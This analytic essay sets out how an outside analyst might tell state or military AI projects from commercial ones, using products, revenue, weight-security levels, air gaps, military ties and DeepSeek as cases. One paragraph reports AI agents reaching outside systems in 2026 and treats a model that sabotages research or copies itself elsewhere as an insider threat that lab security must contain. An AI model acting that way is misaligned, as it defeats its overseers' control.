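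- **Security:** The institute announces its goal openly, and CSET urges governments to follow such work through public sources.
- **Staff:** Zhu came from the University of California, Los Angeles. CSET adds that the institute recruited some 30 leading scientists educated in the United States and Britain, several of them under US government programmes. An analyst looking for officers would have found professors.
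- **Training data:** The institute wants AI to have common sense about the physical world, which does not call for radar returns or intercepted signals.
- **Automated AI research:** Its published approach starts from human cognition and neuroscience, not from AI systems that build better ones.

The institute therefore shows one sign, which is nearly worthless as evidence, while SSI shows three. An analyst who only counted signs would have been more suspicious of SSI, a venture-funded company, than of a state institute whose director compared it to a bomb programme.

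BIGAI is probably strategic in the geopolitical sense. CSET says BIGAI's sponsors regard it as a key element in global competition, and a state founded it with no obvious need for commercial return. The case for a military purpose is much weaker. Zhu was comparing the programmes' importance, and a scientist addressing officials who can fund him has a strong incentive to choose a flattering comparison. The Jamestown Foundation argues that Chinese policy treats breakthroughs in AGI and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one strategy, so state funding alone doesn't show which of the two aims a project serves.

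Zhu's statement is useful evidence, even though such statements are easy to make. A laboratory trying to seem harmless would avoid a comparison with nuclear weapons, so the statement is unlikely to be a disguise, though it may well be an exaggeration. CSET learned more about the institute's aims from its public statements than it could have from satellite images.

### Token products and real revenue

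A state laboratory worried that having no products would reveal its purpose could release a simple chatbot or a free model. This would cost little compared with a budget of billions, and the main work could continue. Iraq used animal feed production as a cover for its biological weapons plant at Al Hakam, and American officials could still call the medicines at Sudan's Al Shifa factory a cover after reporters had found them. Even a large number of free users is weak evidence of commercial intent, because a sponsor can pay for their computing.

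Revenue is harder to fake if it comes from many independent customers and outsiders can check it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, is the best current example. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, and more than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million. Together they brought in at least $2.9 billion. A sponsor might recover money that it paid to itself through false customers, but it would need thousands of companies, with their own staff and accounts, to keep the secret. Executives who mislead investors in such a filing also risk lawsuits and prosecution.

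Anthropic's customers may be less independent than their number suggests. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five unnamed customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) found that nearly half of its first-half sales came through three cloud companies, all of which also invest in Anthropic and supply its computing. Those companies have many customers of their own, so this is no reason to think the demand is false. But an analyst who looked only for direct customers would have missed almost half of those sales.

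Figures that a company has not published in formal accounts deserve less trust. Newcomer's *Competing ARR Estimates & Fuzzy Valuation Math in the Spotlight* describes how reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue differed by $20 billion, when the widely cited figure was $70 billion. Much of the confusion was about whether to include the share of sales that partners keep. An S-1 is more reliable, but auditors normally examine only the annual accounts fully and the most recent months less closely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's filing lacked full statements for the third quarter, which had ended only 26 days earlier.

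Genuine revenue shows that a project has a commercial purpose, but the project may also have another purpose. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If a company of that size gave a tenth of its computing to secret government work, it would spend almost $900 million on it in six months, and its customers and sales could look the same. To detect that work, an analyst would need to know how the company divides its computing, which can't be determined from its income.

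### Rating

The absence of products is a weak sign of strategic intent in a young laboratory. If 60 per cent of strategic projects have no products, which is a guess, and 19 to 66 per cent of commercial ones have none, as in the comparisons above, the likelihood ratio is about 0.9 to 3. The absence of products would then change a 2 per cent chance of strategic intent to between just under 2 and about 6 per cent. A moderate rating is reasonable for a project that has spent far more than any known private laboratory without products, has sold nothing for years and has no identifiable private investors.

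A strategic project can easily hide its lack of a product by releasing a token one. A commercial start-up without a product can falsely appear strategic at almost no cost, because it has no sales to give up, but going without a product would ruin a company that depends on its customers. Large, audited revenue from many independent customers is a moderate sign of commercial intent and is hard to fake, but it counts for less when the state is also a major customer or owner.

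## Evidence from security measures and isolated networks

Reports of guards made analysts suspicious of the plants at Rabta and Al Shifa. They were right to suspect Rabta, but Al Shifa probably had no guards. An AI project has even more reason to have strong security, because its most valuable product is a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies that file has the model. A state that wanted a lasting advantage from AI would need to keep the file from other states, so most strategic projects probably have strong security. It is less clear how many commercial projects do too.

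### What an outsider can see

Fences, guard posts and warning signs are visible in satellite images and to passers-by. Photographs taken before the roof goes on may show thick walls or metal shielding. Companies sometimes advertise for counter-intelligence staff or people with security clearances. Travel restrictions usually become known through the people they affect, as in the reports about DeepSeek's staff.

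The measures that most clearly separate a very secure project from an ordinary one are hard to observe from outside. An outsider cannot count the people who have access to the model weights, or tell whether teams know about each other's work. An air gap, the physical separation of a network from all outside networks, is also hard to see. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for the most secure AI laboratories that would let a single air-gapped network join offices and data centres in different cities through encrypted links. A fibre-optic cable running into a building therefore does not show that the building is connected to the internet. An intelligence service would probably need the network plans or a source inside the project to confirm an air gap.

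### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, provides the usual scale for this kind of security. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and draws on interviews with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about which attackers could carry out each one. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should stop, and every level includes the measures of the levels below it. The last column of the table is an editorial judgement.

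| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | What might show outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Nothing |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews | Guards |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Insider-threat programme, very few permitted ways to reach the weights | Little more than at SL2 |
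| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors | More guards |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence | Heavy guarding, perhaps shielded buildings |

RAND places guards at the second of its five security levels, which it describes as little more than thorough industry practice, so guards at a data centre are normal.

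At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. Strict rules on data transfer should stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would keep out anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Two projects with the same purpose could therefore choose very different levels of security because their security chiefs disagreed about what works.

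The draft standard sets out how to build to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 highly expert people with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. The weights sit in enclaves inside the air-gapped network, and a physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief who got past every other defence. With illustrative figures of two terabytes for the model and one megabit per second for the link out of the enclave, copying the model would take about six months. Staff pass through up to five tiers of vetting, and only those in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort.

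Thiergart and colleagues' draft for private laboratories would have buildings follow the relevant parts of ICD 705, the American government's construction standard for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. A foreign analyst who recognised that standard in a half-built data centre would naturally suspect an intelligence agency, even if the building belonged to a private laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic for contributing, but this does not mean that either company has adopted the draft.

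They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough on its own, and suggest that it may need classified contracts or new legal powers. A company might therefore take on classified government work partly to protect its commercial secrets, and an outsider would see both heavy security and a military tie.

### Why companies want the same protection

The commercial and national reasons for protecting weights are hard to separate because the same security measures serve both. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a theft could damage both the developer's business and its country's technological lead. The same measures also protect against a thief who could strip out the model's safeguards and pass it on.

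Companies also have methods to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of these improvements could therefore match that performance with roughly a third of the computing. Some of the ideas are simple enough to pass on in conversation, so securing the servers does not protect them. At the top two of the five levels in this second RAND scale, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would expect compartmented sites, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. They do not claim that every company should go that far. But even travel limits, which resemble those of a weapons programme, have the straightforward business purpose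 of keeping methods from rivals.

An air gap used to be harder to explain commercially. RAND assumed in 2024 that companies needed their models online so that customers could use them. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to change as automated AI research develops, because a leading model may then be worth more to its owner for doing research than as a product. Their main example of a project that needs SL5 is a laboratory close to fully automating its research, which is also the kind of project that MAIM is meant to deter. The group behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company that did so would seem to a foreign government to be isolating itself at the most alarming moment, although it might only be protecting its investment.

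Some security measures are meant to contain the AI. AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems in 2026, and both companies tightened their controls afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a kind of insider threat, and note that the defences against it overlap heavily with those against foreign states. An outsider who learned that a company had cut its test machines off from the internet could not easily tell whether it was worried about its own AI or a foreign state.

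A company can even keep secrets from its own government. A former researcher told Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security, that laboratories were trying to crack down on staff suspected of talking to the US government. If that is right, some of the secrecy at American laboratories was evidence of distance from the state.

### How far the laboratories have moved

Harris and Harris (2025), the founders of Gladstone AI, found weak security almost everywhere they looked during a year-long study of how the United States could build and protect a national superintelligence project. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured large data centres with former special forces soldiers. Their April 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, describes physical and digital gaps that would let a competent adversary easily take valuable secrets. Data centres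 also depend on key parts made in China, many of which the manufacturers could alter for spying or sabotage, and replacing those suppliers would take years.

They concluded that all the leading American laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had access to them. One researcher described a running joke that their company was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything the company did.

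Harris and Harris's general finding of weak security is more convincing than their claim, attributed to insiders, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Most of their sources are anonymous, and parts of the text are blacked out. The public cases they cite include a phishing campaign against OpenAI employees and a former Google engineer who took trade secrets to Chinese firms. These show that people were trying to get in and sometimes succeeded, but they are not thefts of a leading model's weights. Harris and Harris also want the government to start preparing secure sites immediately, and alarming findings help make that case.

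Even so, the report is useful evidence about the false-alarm rate. If the world's richest AI companies had poor security in early 2025, a project with a sealed network and government-style vetting would have stood out, and it would have been reasonable to ask who needed that much protection and why.

Outsiders know much less about the position in late 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, points out that companies do not publish their security levels, and says that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, which falls short even of SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already take the measures at the lower levels of their scale. The task force behind the draft standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published a proposal for a national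 sprint to reach SL5. There would be little need for either if a laboratory had already reached SL5. The leading companies are probably well short of that level but moving towards it.

### Isolated networks for sale

Some AI systems are isolated because a customer asked for it. In 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network with no internet connection for American intelligence agencies. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud service and has offered its Gemini models on it since 2025. Cohere, a Canadian developer whose clients include the Royal Bank of Canada, offers to install its models on a customer's own machines, with an air gap if the customer wants one. Regulators expect banks to protect their account records, and some banks would rather run a model on their own systems than send those records elsewhere.

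RAND's researchers counted this arrangement, in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises, among the five settings in which a developer has to protect its weights. The isolation shows that the customer has sensitive data. It is almost no evidence of why the developer built the model, which may be the same one that millions of people use through an app. A ministry could use an air-gapped data hall for a strategic project or for summarising tax files. Before drawing any conclusion, an analyst would need to know whether the hall trains new models or only runs a purchased one, because a buyer doesn't need the chips and researchers that training requires.

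### Beijing Military City

In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that China was building a complex on about 1,500 acres, some 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. American officials thought it was a wartime command centre, ten times the size of the Pentagon. According to Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon*, which relays the newspaper's findings, signs at the site warned against drones and photography, and guards at one gate said entry was prohibited. A former American intelligence official said the size and partly buried design suggested a replacement for the Cold War command centre in the nearby Western Hills.

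Others who had seen the evidence were less sure. Renny Babiarz, a former American imagery analyst, saw several possible underground facilities, possibly linked by passages, but told the newspaper that a full assessment needed more information. Taiwan News reported that nobody had yet spotted a military presence there. A Taiwanese researcher quoted in UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing* thought the site might be an administrative complex or a large training centre.

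In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, raises the further possibility that the complex could hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence. Its cover as a command centre would explain the guards and the digging, and the site has room for a very large campus. He argues that one large campus trains models more efficiently than several distant ones because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. Webster says that his preliminary search, done without specialist training, found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities".

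His size comparison is weak. He compares the 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but 92 acres is about four million square feet, the floor space Meta announced for its buildings. The land for that project covers about 2,250 acres, so Meta's site is larger than the one in Beijing. Spare land is also weak evidence, because most large military bases have some.

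Webster adds that a Chinese government committed to a secret programme would try to conceal any evidence. Concealment could explain why nobody has found anything if the theory is true, but it cannot make the theory more likely. Suppose a hidden AI campus had a 70 per cent chance of escaping notice so far, and a plain command centre had a 95 per cent chance of producing no reports of such a campus, with the other 5 per cent allowing for false reports. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 70/95, or about 0.74, and would lower a 2 per cent chance of a hidden campus to about 1.5 per cent. If the concealment were perfect and there were no false reports, the ratio would be 1. Finding nothing could count in the theory's favour only if observers were more likely to report signs of a campus where there was none than where there was one.

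The guards do not help either. They would be there with or without an AI campus, as Webster's own argument requires.

Power and heat would be better evidence. A command centre needs electricity, but probably far less than the hundreds of megawatts that a leading AI campus draws, so a substation and transmission lines on that scale would be hard to explain by a command centre alone. Releasing that much heat into the lake would also be hard to hide. Pumps would have to move about 24 cubic metres of lake water every second to remove one gigawatt of heat by warming the water by 10°C. In winter, the discharge might leave a patch of open water in the ice that a satellite could photograph. A smaller hall would be easier to hide, but it would lose the advantage of scale that makes the site attractive in Webster's account. Delivery records for tens of thousands of advanced chips, or testimony from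 an engineer who had installed them, would be even stronger evidence.

Some opportunities to observe construction are passing. Al Jazeera (2026) compared satellite images from January and April 2026 and found that builders were roofing several of the central blocks. Noticeably fewer cranes were on site by April, so part of the work may be nearly finished.

A large AI campus in a military bunker would fairly clearly serve a strategic purpose, since armies do not usually run consumer chatbots. But that conclusion would depend on the chips and the site's owner.

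### Strategic projects with ordinary security

A state could try to avoid attention by giving its project the same fence, guards and staff checks as any commercial data centre, but that would make the project easier to steal from. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so an excellent network defence would not help much if a thief could walk in past reception. If Harris and Harris are right about American laboratories, a secret state programme inside one of them in early 2025 might have lost its work to China within months. It would also have failed to hide its purpose, because a spy who can copy the weights can probably read the project's plans too.

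The state could reduce the risk of exposure by relying on security measures that can't be seen from the street. Staff vetting, compartmented access, signed software and limits on outgoing data would all fit inside a plain building. The building would still be vulnerable to physical intrusion, but less so if it is on the state's own territory and police can watch the neighbourhood discreetly. Visible signs of security are therefore fairly easy to suppress, especially at home.

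Heavy security does not guarantee secrecy either. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* relays a Reuters report that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine for making advanced chips, something Washington had spent years trying to prevent. Former engineers of the Dutch company ASML had reverse-engineered the company's technology. The project looks strategic and had the security one would expect, but a private firm copying a competitor's machine would also have kept visitors out, if only for fear of being sued. Reporters had to establish what the laboratory was making.

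### Rating

Unusual security is now a weak sign of strategic intent, and it is getting weaker. Suppose a well-informed outsider would see it in 70 per cent of strategic projects. If 20 per cent of comparable commercial projects showed it in early 2025, the likelihood ratio was a moderate 3.5, and seeing the sign would have raised a 2 per cent chance of strategic intent to about 7 per cent. If the commercial share has since risen to 50 per cent, the ratio is 1.4 and the chance rises only to about 3 per cent. The 70, 20 and 50 per cent figures are guesses, but there is much stronger evidence that the commercial share is rising. If leading laboratories reach SL5 by the end of the decade, they could show unusual security almost as often as strategic projects do.

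A project that isolates all its work for years and gives no customer access to its models would be more suspicious than one that isolates only its research. But much of that extra suspicion comes from the lack of customers, which is already counted under the sign about missing products.

A project can easily use fences, guards and warning notices to give a false sign of its intent. Using full SL5 protection this way would be a heavy burden, because it slows down researchers and restricts how they can work with the model. Hiding a true sign is easy if the project only has to make its building look ordinary. It is riskier if the project has to give up real protection, and the risk could be very great for a state whose main advantage is a model that nobody else has.

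## Evidence from staff, contracts and military ties

A project's staff, board and contracts sometimes show whom it works for, while its guards and fences seldom do. Nearly every leading AI company now has some tie to a defence ministry or an intelligence service, so an analyst learns little from finding one. How much control the tie gives the armed forces over what the project does is more important.

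### From advice to command

The table ranks five ties by how strongly they might indicate strategic intent. The likelihood ratios are editorial guesses that compare strategic projects with commercial AI companies of similar size.

| Tie | Usual commercial reason for it | Can outsiders see it? | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired officer on the board | Advice on security, introductions to government buyers | Usually, because companies announce it | 1 to 1.5 |
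| Executives in the military reserve | Contacts, prestige, a wish to serve | Often in the United States | 1 to 1.5 |
| Defence contract | Revenue | Often, unless it is classified | 1 to 2 |
| Serving officers seconded to the project | Fitting a product to a military customer | Rarely | 3 to 8 |
| Military control of budget and priorities | Almost none | Rarely | Above 10 |

A retired general on a board has one vote and attends a few meetings a year. An executive who joins the reserve owes the army some of his time, but the army gains no authority over his employer. A defence contract makes the army a customer, which can complain or cancel the contract but cannot tell the company to stop serving its other customers.

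Seconded officers stay on the government's payroll while they work inside the project. Software companies often host a customer's staff during an installation, so three officers testing a screen layout are weak evidence of strategic intent. Thirty officers who stay for years and help choose the training data would be hard to explain as customer service. As in nuclear programmes, rare skills are stronger evidence than the number of officers, and long experience of missile guidance would be an especially good clue.

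Military control of a project's budget and priorities is nearly the same thing as strategic intent. If a ministry decides what the project trains next and can take chips away from paying customers, the project is working for the ministry. The evidence of this control is in internal orders and accounts, so an analyst may need an insider to find it. A general's seat on the board is easier to find because it appears in a press release, but it shows almost nothing about intent.

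A commercial project that supplies the military can look much like a project run for the military. To tell them apart, an analyst would want to know whether the work would continue without the military, whether the company can refuse a military request, who owns the finished model, and who decides what to train next. The military's share of revenue is only partial evidence, because a company may sell to the military purely for profit.

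### Counting ties in China

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), gives the broadest public count of Chinese ties. Strider is an American company that sells intelligence about foreign organisations. SCSP is a non-profit founded by Eric Schmidt, one of the three people who proposed MAIM. Their researchers started with 207 AI data centres owned by Chinese organisations and identified 318 owners, operators and technology providers. They then added the direct parent companies of the 228 businesses among those 318, which brought the total to 856 organisations.

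They found that 88 of the 856 had at least one tie of three kinds:

- **Military (59 organisations):** the organisation is, for example, a registered supplier to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), or the US government has named it a Chinese military company.
- **Defence industry (53):** it has a relationship such as buying from or selling to one of the state arms conglomerates.
- **Restricted entities (29):** it is an owner, subsidiary, supplier or customer of an organisation on an American restriction list.

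Some organisations have more than one kind of tie. The definition is so broad that a company that sells office software to an arms maker could count the same as one that builds its targeting system. A tie also doesn't show that the data centre itself does military work. Parent companies that the researchers added at the second stage make up more than 60 per cent of the 856.

Strider also has a commercial reason to find danger. It advertises the survey on a page that invites readers to book a product demonstration. Readers have to email the company to see the sources, so outsiders cannot easily check the 88 cases.

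The low total could mislead an analyst in the opposite direction, by making military ties look like a strong sign of strategic intent. Suppose 2 per cent of the 856 organisations, about 17, are strategic, and all of them have ties. Then 71 of the other 839 also have ties, which gives a false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent and a likelihood ratio of almost 12. But the 839 include local authorities and hundreds of parent companies, many of which probably develop no AI. Ties are far more common among the large developers an analyst would worry about. If 80 per cent of the commercial developers in that group have a tie, the ratio for the group cannot exceed 1.25.

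Research partnerships are no better for telling strategic projects from commercial ones. Since 2017, 25 of the 318 organisations directly involved in the data centres have worked on AI research with a PLA-affiliated institute. Eighteen of those 25 have also worked with organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Japan.

The companies in the survey's case studies have very different ties to the military. Zhipu, which develops the ChatGLM language models, is a registered PLA supplier and appears in the army's procurement records, but Strider and SCSP report no direct evidence that the army is using its models. Beijing Huaru Technology, a publicly listed company, builds combat simulators and an AI model for military command. When the army temporarily banned it from bidding because of collusion and false bids, it claimed to have won other orders worth about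 $52 million in 2024. If its shareholders mainly want profit, Huaru is commercial by the definition used here, even if its software worries foreign militaries.

### What the Chinese army buys

Purchases are better evidence than registrations, because they show that money changed hands. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked some results by hand. The goods included language models, drones and training simulators.

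At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parents where they could, and studied the 338 organisations that had won two or more. Of these, 243 were companies that do not report state ownership, which they call nontraditional vendors. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

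The state companies' contracts averaged $747,340, and the vendors' averaged $170,048. Based on Epoch AI's figures for construction costs, $170,048 would pay for two or three powerful AI chips and their share of a data centre. A contract of that size can hardly explain why anyone built a large AI project.

Companies also have ordinary business reasons to want the army as a customer. McFaul and colleagues note that a small public contract can lead to invitation-only work with higher profit margins, and that registered military suppliers receive subsidies and prestige. They counted 3,789 organisations that had bid at least once, and these might well include ambitious start-ups with no interest in geopolitics.

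For one company in the data, Sichuan Tengden, the evidence from staff and products agrees. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and it later sold a complete combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. The founder's career would have been a reasonable early clue, but the sale made that clue largely unnecessary.

Lists of institutions with known military links would have missed some of the suppliers. East China Normal University won five contracts, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rated its defence risk as low in its tracker of Chinese universities. The data also leave out classified purchases, and many of the vendors almost certainly have state links that they do not report. Both commercial and strategic companies therefore have more ties than the public data show.

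### Ties that governments declare

Analysts often use another government's blacklist as a shortcut for judging intent. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese companies that it says aid the PLA. Tencent had been on the list since 2025. Alibaba said there was "no basis" for its listing and denied being part of any military-civil fusion strategy, according to Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*. John McEntee, a former White House official and paid lobbyist for Tencent, argued in Business Today's *US escalates pressure on China* that by the same logic Ford and General Motors would be American military companies. The comparison is fair as far as car factories go.

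The list also changes for reasons unrelated to the companies. In February the Pentagon published a version that left out two Chinese memory-chip makers, then withdrew it within minutes. Business Today relays a report that security officials feared the omission would look like a concession before a summit between the two presidents. The June version restored both companies. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military* recounts that an earlier designation, of the sensor maker Hesai, led to a lawsuit, and that the Pentagon briefly removed the company. Under Strider and SCSP's definition, a company gains a military tie on the day the Pentagon lists it, even if its business has not changed.

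### American companies under the same test

The leading American developers have most of the ties that the US government finds suspicious in Chinese developers. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December, it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini. Meta has let American defence agencies use its Llama models since 2024.

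Some military ties are personal. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. A year later, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that had not yet released a product.

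A Chinese analyst who applied Strider and SCSP's definition would find a military tie at all five of the large American developers. OpenAI would have especially many: a former intelligence chief on the board, an army officer in charge of products, a Pentagon contract, a model on an isolated network for the intelligence agencies, and a release that the company limited at the government's request. The analyst could easily conclude that the United States had fused its civilian and military AI more completely than China had.

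The analyst would be right to conclude that these companies mix commercial and strategic aims to some degree, and to expect the army to use their best models. But the evidence doesn't show that they exist mainly to serve the Pentagon. Even if Anthropic had received the full $200 million in six months, that would have been about 1.2 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

A dispute in early 2026 is better evidence about control than any of these appointments. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A project under military command could not normally refuse its commanders' terms and take them to court. Losing the contract would cost a company of Anthropic's size little, but the Pentagon's label also threatened its sales to other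 defence contractors, which made the refusal more convincing as evidence of independence. A suspicious analyst in Beijing might still think the dispute was staged, or note that the government had punished a company for refusing its terms.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from financial trading. The fund used AI to trade shares and had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. The chips therefore had a commercial explanation, but Liang's plans for DeepSeek were not conventionally commercial. He told Chinese interviewers that the goal was artificial general intelligence and that he was in no hurry to make money, which is similar to what the founders of American neolabs say.

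The careers of DeepSeek's researchers provide little evidence about military links. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half of those whose histories they could establish had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. A state that wanted a loyal workforce might choose people trained only in China, but so would a company that hires young graduates from nearby universities. The study examined where China gets its talent and was not designed to identify military officers.

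The Chinese government has since begun to control where some of them travel. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, describes officials telling selected founders, researchers and executives, including staff at DeepSeek and Alibaba, that they needed approval before going abroad. Beijing had long placed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but rarely on people in private firms. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA relayed a September Bloomberg report that some executives' spouses and children now needed permission too.

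These limits are good evidence that the government considers DeepSeek's staff valuable to the country, but weak evidence of the company's purpose, because officials also imposed them on a large online retailer. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that there is a simple economic reason for the limits, which is that American companies offer salaries of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Beijing also fears losing technology, and in 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

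The main allegation of military support comes from one unnamed senior official at the US State Department. In June 2025, the official told Reuters, in an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2025), that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that DeepSeek had gone beyond letting the army download its published models by providing technology services to PLA research institutions, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. The official also accused DeepSeek of sharing user data with Beijing's surveillance services and of trying to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in South-East Asia.

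Reuters could not verify the procurement records, and the official would not say whether the attempts to get chips had succeeded. Even if they had, that would not distinguish strategic from commercial intent, because a commercial laboratory needs the same chips. The 150 mentions are also ambiguous, because DeepSeek publishes its model weights and anyone can build a product on them. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that the army bought DeepSeek-based tools mostly from other private companies. A notice that specifies DeepSeek's software may therefore have brought the company no money and no contact with the army. Notices that name DeepSeek as the contractor would be much stronger evidence. CSET's data end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous, so they cannot resolve the ambiguity.

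The army's use of a model is weak evidence of its developer's intent. Huaru connected its military model to DeepSeek's, but Strider and SCSP also report that another Chinese company built its military platform, Tianji, partly on a leading American language model. That is not a reason to think the American developer works for the PLA.

An American interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, which would have required American suppliers to obtain licences. A year later the government had still not added it, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). The committee's approval is better evidence than one official's interview, but listing requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company acts, or might come to act, against American security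 or foreign policy interests, not proof that it serves an army.

DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters about privacy and chips or to Bloomberg about the travel limits. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries did not reply to the allegations in 2025 either. On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security banned civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products because they might send sensitive data to China. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security, according to The Straits Times' *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies*. Her reply did not address the claim of military support, but that claim was not the reason for the ban.

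No one has yet proven that DeepSeek has done custom work for the PLA, that serving officers work there, or that any part of the state directs its research. The company looks most like a private laboratory whose models the army uses and whose staff the government has come to treat as a national asset. If the government tightens its control over those staff, DeepSeek could become a strategic project even without hiring military personnel.

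### When researchers stop publishing

People can also reveal a project by disappearing from public view. In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched a university library in Voronezh for responses to a discovery he had made about uranium. He found none, and noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb programme. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so it is hard to say how much the letter influenced Stalin.

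Flyorov knew how physicists normally published. In 1939 and 1940, they had rushed papers on fission into print, and then many of them, at rival universities, stopped publishing on the subject at about the same time. Few had a product to protect, and their countries were at war. If 80 per cent of secret weapons programmes and 10 per cent of ordinary research groups had stopped publishing in this way, the likelihood ratio would have been 8 in favour of a weapons programme.

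AI companies now have commercial reasons to withhold research too, since competitors can copy published methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and methods, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some of its most valuable papers for six months. If 60 per cent of commercial laboratories don't publish their best work, the ratio in the example falls from 8 to 1.3.

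Silence may still be informative on subjects with few civilian buyers, such as finding submarines from faint sounds. It would also be informative if a group of specialists disappeared from conferences, patents and staff pages together, and no known company had hired them. The analyst first has to rule out gaps in the data. For example, CSET's contract data lack a set of notices from the first four months of 2023, and a careless reader could mistake the return of such notices after that for a surge in military buying.

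DeepSeek has published its models and detailed accounts of its methods. This is mild evidence against a secret weapons project. It is weaker evidence about geopolitical aims, since a government that wanted the world to depend on Chinese AI would welcome the models' release. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is similarly open, although a state founded it.

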